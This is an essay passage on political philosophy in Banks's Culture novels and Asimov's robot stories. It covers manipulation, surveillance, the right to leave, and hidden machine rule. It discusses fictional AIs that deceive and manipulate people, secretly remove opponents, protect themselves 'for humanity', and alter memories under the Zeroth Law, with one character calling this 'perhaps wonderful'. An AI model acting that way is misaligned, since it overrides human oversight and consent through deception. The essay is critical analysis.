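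### Which cases are still wrongs?

The accounts of manipulation differ on which cases count. The table uses the wider version of the covert account, on which a hidden intention is enough to make influence manipulative. It also treats playing on a weakness as a kind of pressure.

| What the Minds did | Covert account | Trickery account | Pressure account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted and blackmailed Gurgeh | Yes: he didn't know who was behind it | Yes | Yes |
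| Used his games to bring down an empire | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frightened Nicosar with talk of invasion | Partly: the threat was open, its purpose wasn't | Only if it was a bluff | Yes |
| Paid Zakalwe with Livueta's whereabouts | No | No | Arguably |
| Sent Genar-Hofoen to Dajeil under a pretext | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lured the Affront into a theft and a war | Yes | Yes | Arguably, through their greed |

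The treatment of Gurgeh is manipulation on every account, and none of the defences excuses the blackmail. Mills restricts manipulation to changes inside a person's mind, but Gurgeh's case still qualifies because the drone gave him false beliefs as well as a harder choice. The restriction might excuse part of what the plotters did to the Affront, whom they influenced largely by leaving them an opportunity. It doesn't clear the plotters, though, because they also lied to their own ships and to the Culture's citizens.

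Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Nicosar ruled a savage empire, and frightening him helped to end it, so most readers will think the threat was justified. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because much of it just smooths people's dealings with one another. He might regard the *Sleeper Service* as a pushy friend who seats two former lovers next to each other at a wedding. This seems a fair description of the ship's own motive, but one of the former lovers was lured there with an invented secret mission, which goes further than a friend usually would.

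Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulating someone is wrong only when it violates another of their rights. If so, the question in each novel is what the person had a right to. Gurgeh had a right not to be blackmailed, and Ishmethit had a right not to be put in the way of an invasion for a plan he hadn't heard of. The citizens of the Culture presumably had a right to the truth about how a war had started, at least if their votes were supposed to decide whether to fight it. It is difficult to name a right of Zakalwe's that Special Circumstances violated, since he knew the trade, set the price and could leave. On this view he probably has no claim against Special Circumstances, though Livueta does.

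## Anarchist utopia or soft totalitarian rule

The Minds that blackmailed Gurgeh broke no law, because the Culture has none. Banks thought free people would live this way in space, and summarized it as "socialism within, anarchy without". A suspicious reader may think the Culture's rulers are so strong that they no longer need laws. Both readings draw on the same scenes, so it helps to know what each kind of society would look like.

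### Four kinds of regime

Anarchists believe that government is harmful and unnecessary. Norman quotes George Woodcock's definition of anarchy as "the state of being without a ruler", which needn't mean disorder. Anarchists expect people to cooperate, and to restrain one another when necessary, without anyone having standing authority over the rest.

A minimal state has a government, but it does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory, and even a minimal state claims that monopoly.

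An ordinary dictator wants obedience and may not care if people grumble at home. A totalitarian ruler also wants to control what people believe, and so takes over schools, newspapers and clubs and treats private disagreement as a crime.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French writer who had travelled around the United States, worried about a gentler kind of rule. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined an enormous protective power that would look after people's needs and pleasures. It would resemble a parent, but would keep people children for good instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would rarely force anyone to do anything. People could still vote for their guardians now and then, and having chosen them would console people for being under their care.

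The term "soft totalitarian" combines the last two regimes, although Tocqueville's rulers don't need anyone to believe in them. Four tests help tell the regimes apart.

| Regime | Who uses force | What the rulers know | Who shapes beliefs | What happens to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | No special body | There are no rulers | People persuade one another | They go their own way |
| Minimal state | The state, against violence and theft | What it needs to stop crime | Families, friends, churches, the press | They campaign openly |
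| Totalitarian rule | The ruler, for any purpose | As much as possible | The ruler | The ruler punishes them |
| Mild despotism | The ruler, who seldom needs to | A great deal, so as to help | Comfort, which makes people passive | Few people bother to oppose |

### Why Banks expected anarchy in space

Banks based his case on how hard it is to control people who live in space. An army can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a ship or habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient and may be able to move. A government could easily destroy it, but would then lose everything it produced. Banks also writes that if a government rounds up and kills a hundred rebels, there will be two or three hundred by the end of the day. He admits that a government might win many times, and that the Culture's history could easily have gone differently at this stage, but argues that the rebels need to win only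 once.

People in each habitat would know that they depended on one another and on their machinery to stay alive. Banks thought this would lead them to share and cooperate, whatever economic system they had started with.

The claim that rebels need to win only once could also apply to tyrants. A free society may have to keep winning, since a tyrant with good enough weapons might never give anyone a second chance. To rule this out, Banks needs some reason why freedom is harder to overturn than tyranny, and the difficulty of besieging a spaceship is only part of that reason.

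The argument also concerns whether one power could rule many habitats, and it has little bearing on who rules inside each one. If anything, people who would die without life support are easier to rule for whoever controls it, and on an Orbital the Hub controls it.

In relations between its habitats, the Culture does look anarchic, because it seems to let large parts of itself leave peacefully, as hardly any state on Earth has done. The Peace faction broke away rather than fight the Idirans, and it still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals outside the main Culture. Banks mentions no attempt to force them back.

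### Manners and the slap-drone

Inside a habitat, manners mostly take the place of laws. People may stop inviting an offender to parties, stop speaking to him, or publish sarcastic anonymous stories about him on the information network. Manners cover practical things, such as how much air travel is acceptable on a particular part of an Orbital. They also cover at least one opinion, since it is bad manners to pretend that death isn't natural.

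George Orwell thought anarchism went wrong because, without law, "the only arbiter of behaviour is public opinion", a claim he made about the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels* (quoted in Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of George Orwell’s ‘Politics vs. Literature’*, 2021). He thought public opinion was less tolerant than law, because a law forbids particular acts while neighbours can disapprove of anything. The Houyhnhnms agreed about nearly everything and needed no police, which he took to be the last stage of totalitarianism.

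His warning fits a village better than an Orbital with fifty billion people on it, where somebody whose neighbours shun him can look for better company. He also won't lose his home or his income if he loses his friends. Some citizens choose to live forever and don't seem to be punished for it, though this must displease people who regard death as a part of life. But manners can still strongly influence someone who cares about his reputation, as Gurgeh did.

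A murderer can't escape the slap-drone by moving away, because it follows them. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh tells an Azadian called Hamin that murderers also stop getting invitations, since everyone can see the drone. Banks adds that there are milder versions for people who are violent but haven't killed anyone.

In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath compares the slap-drone to an ankle monitor, though unlike a monitor it physically prevents the next crime. Heath argues that a society with such machines doesn't need a criminal justice system, so it has eliminated one of the state's central functions. He counts this among the causes of the Culture's anarchism.

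This conclusion seems wrong. The slap-drone does the work of a police officer and a prison guard, and Heath himself says the offender has no choice about it. The trial has disappeared, and Banks doesn't say in his essay who decides that somebody is a murderer, or how she could dispute it. Many anarchists would let a community restrain a killer, and if the neighbours voted on each case, the Culture could claim to be doing just that. Banks mentions a small vote when a parent mistreats a child, but none for the slap-drone.

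Norman suggests that the Culture may be a minimal state, then concludes that it does more than a minimal state would. The Minds provide universities, health care and defence, maintain the landscape, and use slap-drones to watch violent people. People overlook all this because the Minds build it into their surroundings and never ask for taxes. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that nobody governs the Culture. But a state can make people do things as well as provide services, so the slap-drones are better evidence of a state than the universities are.

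Defenders of the anarchist reading can reply that these are rare cases, and that someone who never makes ordinary people do anything doesn't rule them. Suppose one family owns the only well in a village and has never refused anybody water. Nobody would call them the village's rulers, but if they began giving water only to people who voted as they asked, they would be ruling the village without force. Whether the owners rule therefore depends on the conditions they set. The Hub similarly controls what its residents need, but it sets hardly any conditions. It even lent its factories to the man who wanted cable cars, though it disliked the idea. Although it could rule its residents completely, in the novels it seldom does.

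Norman also considers whether the machines are the ones wronged, as slaves. A drone that fetches and advises all day looks rather like the willing slave, a stock character in science fiction who is delighted to serve. Norman replies that the Culture's AIs can stop whenever they like. One drone in *The Hydrogen Sonata* has spent centuries in a remote desert making sand sculptures. Running an Orbital also takes so little of a Mind's attention that the Mind can have a full life of its own.

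These are good reasons to think the Minds aren't slaves, but they are equally good reasons to doubt that the Minds are the humans' servants, because servants who may refuse any order and whom nobody can easily dismiss don't answer to the people they serve.

The Culture is stricter with its misfit machines than with its misfit humans. A human who wants power gets elaborate games. According to Banks, an AI with a similar personality problem has to choose between being redesigned with its cooperation, taking a more limited role and going into restricted exile.

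### A liberal utopia?

In his 2009 New Atlantis essay, Alan Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism, "writ not just large but as large as possible". Liberals want people to live as they choose but generally accept that some authority has to keep the peace, so liberalism fits the slap-drone better than anarchism does. Jacobs adds that, like every utopia, the Culture has its dark places. Some are abroad, as when a Special Circumstances assassin in *Look to Windward* tortures a man to death with no witnesses, but others are at home.

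In November 2026 the critic Paul Graham Raven announced in *cultural critique commencing* that he would reread all of Banks's science fiction with Jacobs's argument in mind. He had long wondered how left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates could both admire the Culture. He suggests that, if the Culture is a liberal society, both groups admire it because they are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to think.

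Each group may also be ignoring the parts of the novels it doesn't like. A magnate can enjoy the spaceships and forget that the Culture abolished money. Banks said he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism, but Raven intends to set the author's politics aside and go by the text. This is reasonable, because we can't tell from Banks's opinions who holds power in the novels.

### What a Hub knows

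Liberals usually want limits on what the authorities may find out, but the Minds watch their residents constantly. According to Jacobs, they do this "to ensure contentment". That is a kinder purpose than a secret police force has, though such a force could use much the same equipment. Norman says the system could support a totalitarian regime if anyone wanted to use it that way.

The Minds have a taboo against looking into people's brains, but doing so would add little to what a Hub could find out by ordinary means, which the taboo doesn't cover. A Hub handles nearly every journey, message and enquiry, so over three or four centuries it could learn where a resident goes, whom she talks to and what she is curious about. Living among billions of others doesn't help her to hide, because the Hub of Masaq' Orbital could in theory hold a separate conversation with every one of its residents at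 once.

Citizens also carry terminals, which they use to talk to the machines. Gurgeh tells Hamin that it is hard to get away with anything when everybody has one. A terminal can save its owner's life. In "The State of the Art", the Contact agent Diziet Sma uses hers to try to get help for a friend being attacked on Earth.

Surveillance controls people mainly when they have something to fear from what the watchers learn. In East Germany, a person could lose a job or a university place if the Stasi took an interest in her. A Culture citizen has no job to lose and breaks no law by complaining, so the Hub can know her opinions but has no obvious way to punish her for them. By this standard, the Culture has the means of a totalitarian state but doesn't behave like one. Its citizens still have to rely on the good character of the Minds, because nothing in the novels seems to limit what a Mind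 may do with ordinary observations.

A Hub could also harm people without punishing them. After watching someone for that long, it would know what to offer him and when, as Special Circumstances knew with Gurgeh.

### Marain, schooling and genes

The way the Minds shape people's beliefs gives more support to the hostile readings. According to Jacobs, they invented Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, language has this effect on Gurgeh. While he speaks almost nothing but the local language in the empire of Azad, a drone notices that his personality is changing. Later, after speaking Marain again for a while, he realises that he is playing the game of Azad "as the Culture", spreading authority across the board instead of arranging his pieces in a hierarchy.

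Most linguists think that a language has only modest effects on how its speakers think, but in Banks's galaxy speaking a different language changes Gurgeh's character within months. This raises the question of which Gurgeh is the real one. The drone seems to regard the Gurgeh who speaks Marain as the normal one, but an Azadian could say that the Culture's language had altered him first.

Newspeak, the official language in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, leaves out the words needed to express rebellious thoughts. Marain, the Culture's language, doesn't seem to do that. Gurgeh was living at home, and presumably speaking Marain, when he complained that the individual was obsolete. Banks also says that not everyone in the Culture speaks it, so it can't be compulsory. But a language might make some thoughts less likely without making them impossible, and people who had spoken nothing else would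 find it hard to tell what they were missing.

Jacobs goes too far when he says that the Minds oversee hormones as well as language and entertainment, since by his own account the drug glands release drugs when the citizen tells them to. He makes a better point about prediction. The Minds manage their own citizens smoothly but badly misjudged the Chelgrians, billions of whom died in a civil war that the Culture had helped to start. Jacobs infers that the Minds' power is largely control over people "who speak their language and use their drugs". A more ordinary explanation is that the Minds have known their citizens since birth, and that comfortable people have fewer reasons to do anything surprising.

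The Culture also teaches its values openly. Banks writes that its citizens learn, from childhood on, that they are lucky, that people elsewhere are suffering, and that their easy life took hard work to achieve. He thinks the Culture would decay without regular reminders. Every society brings up its children with a similar purpose. These lessons differ from propaganda because they are true, so far as the novels show, but an honest education would also have to cover what Special Circumstances does.

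The Culture's treatment of people who crave power comes closest to what Tocqueville feared. Banks says that they tend to be "diverted successfully" into complicated games, without saying who diverts them. Some of the games take place in virtual reality so absorbing that a player can forget the real world exists. Nobody has forbidden him anything, but while he runs an imaginary empire, the real society loses an ambitious man who might have caused trouble or started a political party.

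### Must people who agree have been made to agree?

Boris the Brave argues that the Culture's citizens are so alike that somebody must be controlling them. Even Gurgeh, whom the Culture regards as an oddity, shares nearly all its values, and plenty of people on Earth today are like him. The subcultures are tame. There seem to be no sociopaths, so the Culture has to hire an outsider when it needs one. Boris thinks subtle propaganda could explain this, but he finds genetic changes more likely because they would keep a Culture child safe to have around even if she grew up somewhere else.

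The Culture has thirty trillion people, which is less than four thousand times the Earth's population, rather than the hundred thousand times that Boris says. That is still enough for a wide range of characters.

A visitor who sees no fighting during a day at a school could explain it in several ways. Perhaps the head teacher terrifies the children, the school expels anyone who fights, the children are well fed and busy, or it is an open day. The visitor would learn more by seeing what happened when a fight broke out.

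The Culture's lack of visible dissent could have similar explanations. Material abundance removes many of the things that people on Earth fight about. People who hate the place can leave, and misfits who stay may live in the ordinary homes that the novels seldom visit. When serious disagreements do break out in the novels, over cable cars or the Idiran War, nobody silences the losing side, so these disputes are poor evidence for totalitarian rule.

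Heath explains how this agreement could arise without anyone planning it. In the past, he argues, a culture survived partly because it was useful. A society under constant attack needed to admire courage, and one with factories needed to value punctuality. Once machines meet every practical need, no culture is more useful than another, so the one people find most appealing spreads. On this account, people share the Culture's values because those values spread easily, much as catchy songs do.

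Heath's own examples, however, include a lot of planning. Contact changes other societies deliberately, and Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every people it meets. He quotes Beychae, the retired politician in *Use of Weapons*, who suspects the Culture of believing that machines should run every civilisation and remarks, "Fewer people want that." Banks's essay denies that Contact is trying to produce miniature copies of the Culture. Even so, attraction to the Culture was not what brought down the empire of Azad. Heath's explanation works better for people who were born in the Culture and grew up liking it than for people whose societies it changed.

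Boris suspects that the Minds are under control too. He thinks those who drift too far from the founders' values risk destruction, and the rest behave because they know it. This doesn't fit *Excession* very well, since a group of Minds in that novel plots a war without the others noticing, and the *Grey Area* goes on reading people's minds. Boris had also used an AI to remind himself of the plot, and later deleted a mention of a ship it had made up.

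Boris's claim about genes is better supported, because Banks said something similar. Jacobs quotes a 1996 *Wired* interview in which Banks said that people in the Culture had altered their genetic inheritance "to make themselves relatively sane and rational". Norman reports that Banks hoped such changes could get rid of racism and other hatreds. Part of the agreement among citizens is therefore deliberate. But Banks says that the people made these changes themselves, and Boris offers no evidence that the Minds made them.

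Later generations had no say in the alterations, though nobody chooses the genes they are born with. It would be more worrying if the alterations had removed useful kinds of stubbornness along with cruelty, because a population of very nice people might not resist its rulers even when it ought to. The Culture's humans are capable of resistance, as most of them backed the Idiran War, but the Minds were on their side then.

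The alterations aren't compulsory, either. Banks says some people stay closer to the original human form for aesthetic or philosophical reasons. If the Minds relied on altered genes to keep the population obedient, they would have most reason to worry about these people, but Banks doesn't mention anyone trying to change them.

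## Freedom to leave as an answer

Anyone who objects to the Minds' surveillance, their language or their secret wars can leave the Culture. Banks mentions this almost in passing, but it gives the Minds' defenders a short reply to most complaints. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

1. Anyone may leave the Culture.
2. People who could leave, and stay, accept the way the Minds run it.
3. An arrangement doesn't wrong the people who accept it.
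4. So the Minds' rule doesn't wrong the people who stay.

Governments on Earth have made similar claims about residents who don't emigrate. David Hume replied, in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), that a poor labourer who spoke no foreign language and lived on his daily wages had no real choice about staying. He compared the labourer to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man could leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard didn't show that he accepted the captain's authority.

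Many of the Culture's citizens live on ships, but they are much better placed than Hume's passenger because they are healthy and educated, and the captain will generally let them off wherever they ask. The argument is therefore stronger for the Culture than for any country on Earth.

### The price of leaving

According to Banks, someone who leaves the Culture for another civilisation loses access to its technology. Contact supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it "retains the option of interfering" afterwards.

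These terms protect the locals, since one person with Culture machinery could easily become a tyrant on a poorer planet. The Minds don't seem to have designed them to keep anyone in, but emigrants lose just as much either way. In a passage of *The Player of Games* that Leach quotes, a Hub sends drones to catch people who fall off cliffs. An emigrant to a planet like ours gives up that protection. Banks doesn't say whether emigrants may keep their altered bodies, which let them live for four centuries.

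Political theorists disagree about how much it matters that people may lose a great deal by leaving. Chandran Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, makes freedom of association the basic principle of a free society, which he pictures as a sea with many islands. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the members of each island can set and enforce its rules, while anyone who won't comply leaves or is excluded. The rules may be as strict as the members like, provided that members can leave. Kukathas accepts that leaving may mean giving up a great deal, but thinks this makes the choice hard without making it unfree.

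Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a right to leave has to be realistic. She was thinking of girls in traditional communities that give them less schooling than their brothers, marry them off young and teach them to think little of themselves. Even if nobody locks her in, a woman raised this way has no money or qualifications and may not be able to imagine living anywhere else, so the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, also object to Kukathas that people need the means to leave as well as a right not to be stopped.

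The Culture does very well by Okin's standard. Education lasts for life, nobody depends on a husband or an employer, and a woman who thought men had easier lives could become a man within a year. Finding somewhere to go is harder. According to the summary published with Kukathas's *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), a right to leave depends partly on the society that a person wants to enter. Someone who leaves a strict village can move to a city with jobs and hospitals, but someone who leaves the Culture will probably move somewhere poorer and more dangerous. A few other civilisations in the galaxy are about as advanced.

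The Culture doesn't seem to be at fault for being better than its neighbours, but a leaver could still ask for something to take with her. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused a similar request from two Hutterites, members of a religious farming community that owns everything in common. Their colony had expelled them after they joined another church, and they wanted a share of the colony's property.

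Those two men had at least worked for their colony, whereas neither the people who leave the Culture nor the people who stay have made any of its wealth. Machines produce everything, using energy that Norman describes as effectively limitless, so a leaver seems to have as good a claim as anyone, and the others would lose almost nothing by meeting it. The safety of the locals is a good reason to refuse her weapons, a weaker reason to refuse her medicine, and no reason to refuse her either if she wants to live on an empty moon.

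### Linter stays on Earth

In "The State of the Art", the Contact ship *Arbitrary* studies Earth in the 1970s. Li, who is on board, proposes dropping a tiny black hole into the Earth's core (Yee, 2000), while Linter decides to stay for good. Linter gives up his drug glands and has the rest of his body made more like ours. He tells Sma that people on Earth are more natural because they live the way they have to, while the Culture's people live the way they want to. Sma replies that if being cruder made people more natural, an amoeba would be more natural still.

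The ship thinks Linter is making a mistake, but lets him make it. Leach quotes its explanation: "when I couldn't reasonably decide he was mad – I did what he asked". This is the best evidence in the series that an ordinary person can leave, and that the Minds will even help him, as Baccarini and Perhat would want.

The story also shows that Linter needed the ship's approval. A good friend would have wanted to know whether he was ill before helping him with something so drastic. The ship's test was generous, but the ship both chose the test and judged the result. As far as the story shows, then, anyone a Mind considers sane may leave. A stricter Mind might have taken Linter's wish to live among our wars and cancers as proof that he was mad.

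Linter, the friend Sma tried to save with her terminal, is murdered on Earth and dies of injuries the Culture could have repaired. This doesn't prove that he chose badly. He wanted to live the way people here have to, which includes the risk of being murdered. He had also lived on Earth before he decided, so he understood his choice better than most emigrants do.

Genar-Hofoen, who went to live among the Affront, got his new body in return for carrying out a mission, so his case is weak evidence of what an ordinary citizen could get just by asking.

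### Leaving with a ship

People who leave as a group and take Minds with them give up much less. Norman quotes a passage from *Surface Detail* in which any one of the Culture's largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, could rebuild the entire Culture from scratch. A group that leaves with such a ship need not worry about losing access to the Culture's technology.

The Peace faction left on these terms before the Idiran War, and many of its members have stayed outside because the Culture won't renounce the future use of force.

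Another breakaway group, the Zetetic Elench, appears in *Excession*. Unlike Contact, which tries to change the civilisations it meets, the Elench want to be changed by them. They still have ships with Minds, and one reaches the Excession before the Culture does, with disastrous results for the ship.

Both groups show that people who disagree with the Culture's policies can leave without becoming poor. But Minds run the Peace faction's ships and Orbitals too, so joining it doesn't help someone who objects to machines being in charge. Leaving in comfort requires a Mind that is willing to come along, so a person who wants to be rid of Minds has to give up that comfort, as Linter did.

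Minds can also leave, and far more easily than humans can. The *Sleeper Service* had officially left the Culture and lacked nothing, since a ship's Mind takes its home and factories with it. Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that the partner who could more easily leave a marriage usually had more power within it. The Culture's humans resemble the partner with no income. They live well because the Minds choose to stay with them, and nothing in the novels suggests that humans could run an Orbital without them.

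The philosopher Robert Nozick thought a right to leave could support a whole utopia. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a framework in which people could found any kind of community and others could join or leave it. The Culture is similar in some ways, since a resident who dislikes her Hub can move to another Orbital or onto a ship without losing any comfort. This option probably protects residents from a bad Hub more than the right to leave the Culture does, because they give up nothing by moving.

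Nozick recognised that a community might try to keep its members from leaving, and he allowed for a central authority to enforce their right to leave. The Culture has nobody above the Minds who could do this. Other Minds might disapprove if a Hub kept a resident against her will, but their disapproval never stopped the *Grey Area* from reading people's minds.

### Leaving the universe

Full exit means leaving a society and getting beyond its rulers' reach, with losses one can bear. Linter left the Culture, but Contact could still have found him and interfered. The surest way to get beyond the Minds' reach is Subliming, in which people, or more often whole societies, leave the physical universe for other dimensions. The Sublimed rarely take any further interest in those who remain.

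They also tell the living very little about what it is like. Leach quotes a list from *Excession* of what Culture people can do when they have lived long enough. Besides options such as immortality and storage, it includes leaving the Culture by accepting a standing invitation from one of the galaxy's Elder civilisations. The narrator calls these invitations "open but essentially inscrutable", so someone who accepts one can hardly have compared it with staying. Storage isn't a way of leaving, since the sleeper lies in a machine's care and wakes in whatever society everybody else has made in the meantime.

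Banks's last Culture novel, *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), is about a departure of this kind. The Gzilt, who almost joined the Culture when it was being formed, are a few weeks away from Subliming together. Their holy book turns out to have been an alien researcher's experiment, and a Gzilt politician kills people to keep this secret because he fears it would disrupt the departure. Some Culture Minds learn the truth and decide not to tell anyone, and about 99.9 percent of the Gzilt leave.

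The Minds had a case for saying nothing, since the Gzilt weren't theirs to look after and had already decided to go. But the Gzilt were taking a step that they almost certainly couldn't take back, and most people would first want to know a fact that a politician would kill to hide. Nobody forced the few who stayed behind, including the musician Vyr Cossont, to go, but they couldn't stop the others from going. They lost nearly everyone they knew, while other species arrived to scavenge what was left.

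### Did the Minds shape the wish to stay?

Nozick saw that children were a problem for his framework. They need to hear about other ways of living before they can choose among them, but their parents' community may not want them to. The Culture hides little about other civilisations from its citizens, but its true lessons about the suffering elsewhere make leaving look foolish.

They also learn less directly, through stories. In *The Player of Games*, as Leach points out, the Culture's stories about things going wrong usually open with someone losing a terminal or leaving it behind, much as our fairy tales open with a child straying from the path. A person who grew up on such stories might well be frightened to live anywhere a machine couldn't hear her. Linter's death shows that she would have some reason to be, but the stories may have put her off leaving before she ever thought about it.

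The Culture also attracts people whom the Minds didn't bring up. Banks writes that individuals, groups and even whole lesser civilisations sometimes join it, although Contact doesn't encourage them. In *Look to Windward*, the Chelgrian composer Ziller has rejected his own people and lives on Masaq' Orbital. The crew of the *Arbitrary* grew up in the Culture, but they saw Earth for themselves, and Linter was unusual in wanting to stay there. The Culture's appeal therefore can't be only a product of its schooling, though Earth in the 1970s was a weak alternative.

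So most people who stay probably do like living there, and would still like it if they knew more. But a person can stay without accepting everything about a place. Suppose a woman's landlord reads her letters. She could afford to move, but she stays because her mother lives upstairs. Her staying doesn't give the landlord the right to read them. Similarly, Gurgeh could have left the Culture on the day he was blackmailed, but that doesn't excuse the blackmail.

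Kukathas could drop the claim that people who stay accept everything, and say only that a ruler who lets people leave doesn't hold them by force. This weaker claim is plausible, and it makes the Culture more like a club than a state, at least for anyone who isn't followed by a slap-drone. But club members can have grievances too, and the freedom to resign settles only some of them.

### What leaving cannot change

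In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can use exit, taking their custom or membership elsewhere, or voice, staying and trying to change things. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad school move their children to a better one, the school loses the people who would have complained the loudest. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had often been glad to see their critics go into exile.

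When the pacifists left before the Idiran War, the Culture lost their votes, so it was presumably readier to fight, then and later. Their leaving hasn't led it to renounce force.

Threatening to leave also gives the Culture's humans less influence than it would give people on Earth. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because it was losing doctors, engineers and other skilled workers it needed. The Minds don't need anybody's labour or taxes, which helps explain why they let people go so readily. They would miss the company, and a ship that everyone abandoned would be embarrassed, since Minds judge one another partly by how they treat the people in their care. That might make one arrogant ship behave better, but it wouldn't do much to change a policy that nearly all the Minds supported.

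Hirschman also pointed out that there are some things nobody can leave entirely. A father who sends his children to a private school has left the public one, but he still has to live among the people it educates. In the same way, the war went on after the Peace faction left, and its members had to live in the same galaxy. Leaving was still worth something, because they didn't have to fight or support the fighting, and for a pacifist that may matter more than anything else.

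A citizen who learns what Special Circumstances does abroad might object that it acts in her name, or she might think it should stop. Leaving resolves the first complaint, because Special Circumstances will no longer be acting for her. But leaving won't help the people it is manipulating, who can't leave. If she wants it to stop, she would do better to stay and call for a vote, though it's unclear how much a vote can do against the Minds.

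## Secret and acknowledged machine rule

A Culture citizen who wants to get away from the Minds at least knows that she lives under them. In Asimov's stories of machine rule, people think they govern themselves, so hardly any of them think of leaving.

### "The Evitable Conflict"

In 2052, four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, work out what the world's farms, mines and factories should produce. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, explains that officials follow their answers because people know this is the wisest course. War and famine have ended. No human can check the Machines for faults, because mathematicians calculated an artificial brain, used it to calculate a better one, and arrived at the Machines after ten such steps.

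Deseret News (2026) introduced the story by telling readers that the Machines "are starting to glitch", and Byerley fears the same thing. When he asks a Machine why its advice led to a surplus of steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He then tours the regions, whose officials are not worried. Ngoma, who governs the Tropics, regards his Machine as a labour-saving device that his people could do without. Mackenzie, in the North, calls the Machine a tool.

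Byerley discovers that men connected with several of the faults belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who dislike the Machines. He concludes that they have been ignoring the Machines' answers in order to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society and to bar anyone who won't swear an oath against it from executive and technical jobs.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Society's members couldn't have caused the faults by disobeying, and that the Machines must have wanted the faults to happen. The Machines learn from every executive who departs from their advice. Once a Machine knows how a man tends to disobey, it can give him an answer that is slightly wrong in the opposite direction, so that his disobedience produces the right result.

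In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are quietly removing their opponents from positions of influence. She explains this by the First Law, which protects individual human beings. Because the Machines work for everybody at once, she thinks the law requires them to protect humanity as a whole. She reasons that economic disorder harms humanity more than anything else, and that the destruction of the Machines would be its most likely cause, so they have to protect themselves in order to protect humanity.

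Two of the victims are an engineer, Villafranca, and a factory manager, Vrasayana. Villafranca left the Mexican Canal after a cave-in, protesting that the Machine's figures had been different the first time. Vrasayana's iodine plant failed after the Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning him. Nobody died in the cave-in, and Vrasayana got a lower-paid job at the rival plant. This fits Calvin's belief that the Machines do no more harm than they have to.

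Calvin admits that she is guessing, based on a lifetime's work with robots. The weakest part of her argument is her reading of the Machine's reply. Because the Machine didn't deny that there was an explanation, she concludes that it has one that would hurt people to hear. But a faulty Machine might have given the same reply, and Villafranca may have got his sums wrong. Asimov probably wanted readers to believe Calvin, since nobody in the story refutes her. Still, people living under hidden rulers would seldom have better evidence than hers.

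### Horrible or wonderful?

Byerley protests that, if Calvin is right, humanity has lost its say in its own future. She answers that it "never had any, really", because people were always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand. He exclaims "How horrible!", and she replies "Perhaps how wonderful!" A reviewer at Asimov Reviews understates his reaction by describing him as "vaguely disturbed".

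Byerley had earlier supported Calvin's view when he told her that Europe's wars over religion and royal families never settled anything, and that the quarrels faded when the world changed around them. But if rain alone had wrecked the canal, Villafranca would have been unlucky. On Calvin's account, a Machine decided to end his career and let him take the blame, so he has a complaint against it that nobody could have against the weather. People also had some say before the Machines, since they sometimes voted for things and got them.

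Byerley's own plan would have hurt far more people than the Machines did. He was ready to give up some basic civil liberties and bar every member of the Society from responsible work, whatever they had done. But he would have had to ask the Congress, and the members would have known who was punishing them and why. The Machines' method is gentler, but the people it hurts can't argue with it.

Byerley may be a robot. In "Evidence", the story before this one, a political rival accuses him of being one, and Calvin privately believes it. She tells him that a robot would make an ideal official and would eventually step down in secret, because learning that a robot had ruled them would hurt people, and a robot couldn't hurt them. When Byerley dies, he has his body destroyed so that nobody can ever find out. If Calvin is right, Byerley, the only person horrified by hidden machine rule, had practised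 it himself.

### The Zeroth Law and Daneel Olivaw

Asimov returned to Calvin's version of the First Law thirty-five years later, in *Robots and Empire*. Its heroes are Daneel Olivaw, a robot who can pass for human, and Giskard, a robot who can read and alter minds. According to Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel*, Daneel gets the idea from his human friend, the detective Elijah Baley, who tells him while dying that no single death matters, because each person's work becomes part of a larger whole. Daneel concludes that a robot's first duty is to keep humanity as a whole from harm, whether caused by the robot's actions or by its failure to act. He and Giskard call this the Zeroth Law because it outranks the First.

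A scientist called Amadiro wants to make the Earth's surface radioactive within a few years, and Giskard alters his brain to stop him. Amadiro's assistant, Mandamus, wants to do it over many decades. Giskard lets him, because he thinks humanity will do better if it has to spread among the stars, and then erases Mandamus's memory of it. Giskard can't be sure that he has helped humanity, and the strain of harming people on such uncertain grounds destroys his brain. Before it fails, he passes his powers to Daneel. The people of Earth gradually lose their planet without learning who allowed it. David Langford, reviewing the novel in *White Dwarf*, summed up the new law as roughly "the end justifies the means" and was surprised that Asimov didn't seem worried by it.

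Daneel then guides human history for about twenty thousand years. The novelist Greg Bear calls him a "behind-the-scenes manipulator of human history". He serves as first minister to two emperors under a false name. He encourages the mathematician Hari Seldon to develop psychohistory, a science for predicting how very large populations will behave. He also founds Gaia, a planet on which people, animals and even rocks share one mind, and hopes to extend that mind to the whole galaxy.

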